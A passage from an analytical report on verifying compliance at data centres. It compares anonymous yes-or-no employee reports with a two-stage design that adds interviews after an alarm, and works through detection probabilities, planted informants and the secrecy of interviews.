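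| No violation, and nobody planted | 18% | 1.7% |
| No violation, and one planted employee | 100% | 18% |
| No violation, and two planted employees | 100% | 100% |

If the threshold for an alarm is a report from one person, a rival with a single recruit can cause an alarm whenever it likes. Raising the threshold to two people means the recruit needs an accomplice or someone else's mistaken report, but the verifier then misses more than half of all real violations, including every case in which only one person comes forward.

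But the five people may not decide independently. Suppose that half of all cheating states frighten everyone into silence, while in the other half each person reports with probability 0.6. The average probability of reporting is still 0.3, but the chance of detection is only 49% if the threshold is one report and 46% if it is two. Requiring a second report reduces detection only slightly here, because where people feel safe enough to report, several of them usually do. The verifier will not know which model is closer to the truth until it has some experience.

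Whatever the threshold, a one-bit report gives the verifier nothing to test, so an honest yes cannot be told from a planted one. The report doesn't include which hall the run is in, how many chips it uses or whether the employee saw it herself. The verifier cannot compare it with electricity records, ask an expert whether it makes technical sense or find out who encouraged her to report.

The verifier can rely only on how often a yes occurs at violating and clean sites. If 1% of sites are in violation and nobody plants employees, an alarm from one report raises the probability of a violation to only about 4%. An alarm from two raises it to about 21%, barely above the 20% threshold in the earlier inspection example. If one clean site in twenty has a planted employee, the second figure falls to 16%, below the threshold. These probabilities are a weak basis for searching a data centre, and the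 verifier could show a sceptical government only a count.

### Asking for more only after an alarm

A two-stage design avoids some of this conflict. Every employee first gives a yes-or-no answer, and the verifier asks for details only if somebody says yes, so the company exposes almost nothing during an ordinary visit. If somebody does say yes, the verifier can interview people and test what they say.

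The first stage can use a threshold of one, because a false alarm leads only to more questions. A planted employee could no longer trigger an inspection just by saying yes. She would have to invent a detailed story and defend it, or stay silent and let the alarm lapse.

Some honest people would also stay silent at the second stage, since it is easier to give a secret yes than to explain it to an interviewer. If half of those who say yes are willing to explain, each of the five has a 15% chance of providing an account, and the verifier has a 56% chance of getting at least one account it can check, compared with a 47% chance of detection if it requires two one-bit reports. The two-stage design is more likely to detect a violation as long as at least 40% of those who say yes are willing to talk.

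If both sides see the result a week before the interviews, the company has time to threaten the five people, coach them or send them abroad. The verifier should read the answers and hold the interviews before the group leaves the building, and tell the company the result only months later, along with the results for many other groups.

The interviews also have to happen when there is no alarm, because otherwise a longer visit would reveal one. If 40 employees come at a time and ten interviewers each see four of them for half an hour each, the interviews take two hours. On an ordinary day, the interviewers ask whether the declarations are accurate and draw their other questions from the agreed list. After an alarm, they also invite each employee to describe any violations they know about. The interviews take two hours either way, but employees could still tell the company that the questions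 had changed. To keep this from revealing an alarm, the interviewers could extend the same invitation in the interviews for a few randomly chosen visits without one.

The verifier will spend many hours on interviews that produce nothing. The interviews also let any spies among the interviewers hear more than they would from one-bit reports, which loses some of the secrecy that made those reports attractive. A state with a spy on the verifier's staff might even plant an employee to set off an alarm, hoping that her honest colleagues would reveal something useful. The ban on discussing training methods should therefore still apply after an alarm, and two interviewers from different countries should be present. If an employee can't answer a question about a violation without revealing a trade secret, she can say where the relevant record is, and the verifier can examine it under the rules for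 confidential material.

Sometimes one person will raise an alarm by answering yes, and nobody will explain it. The verifier should not search the site on that answer alone, but it can re-examine the evidence it already has without alerting the company. It can also include the same employees in the next round of visits, when someone who was too frightened to talk the first time may be willing to.
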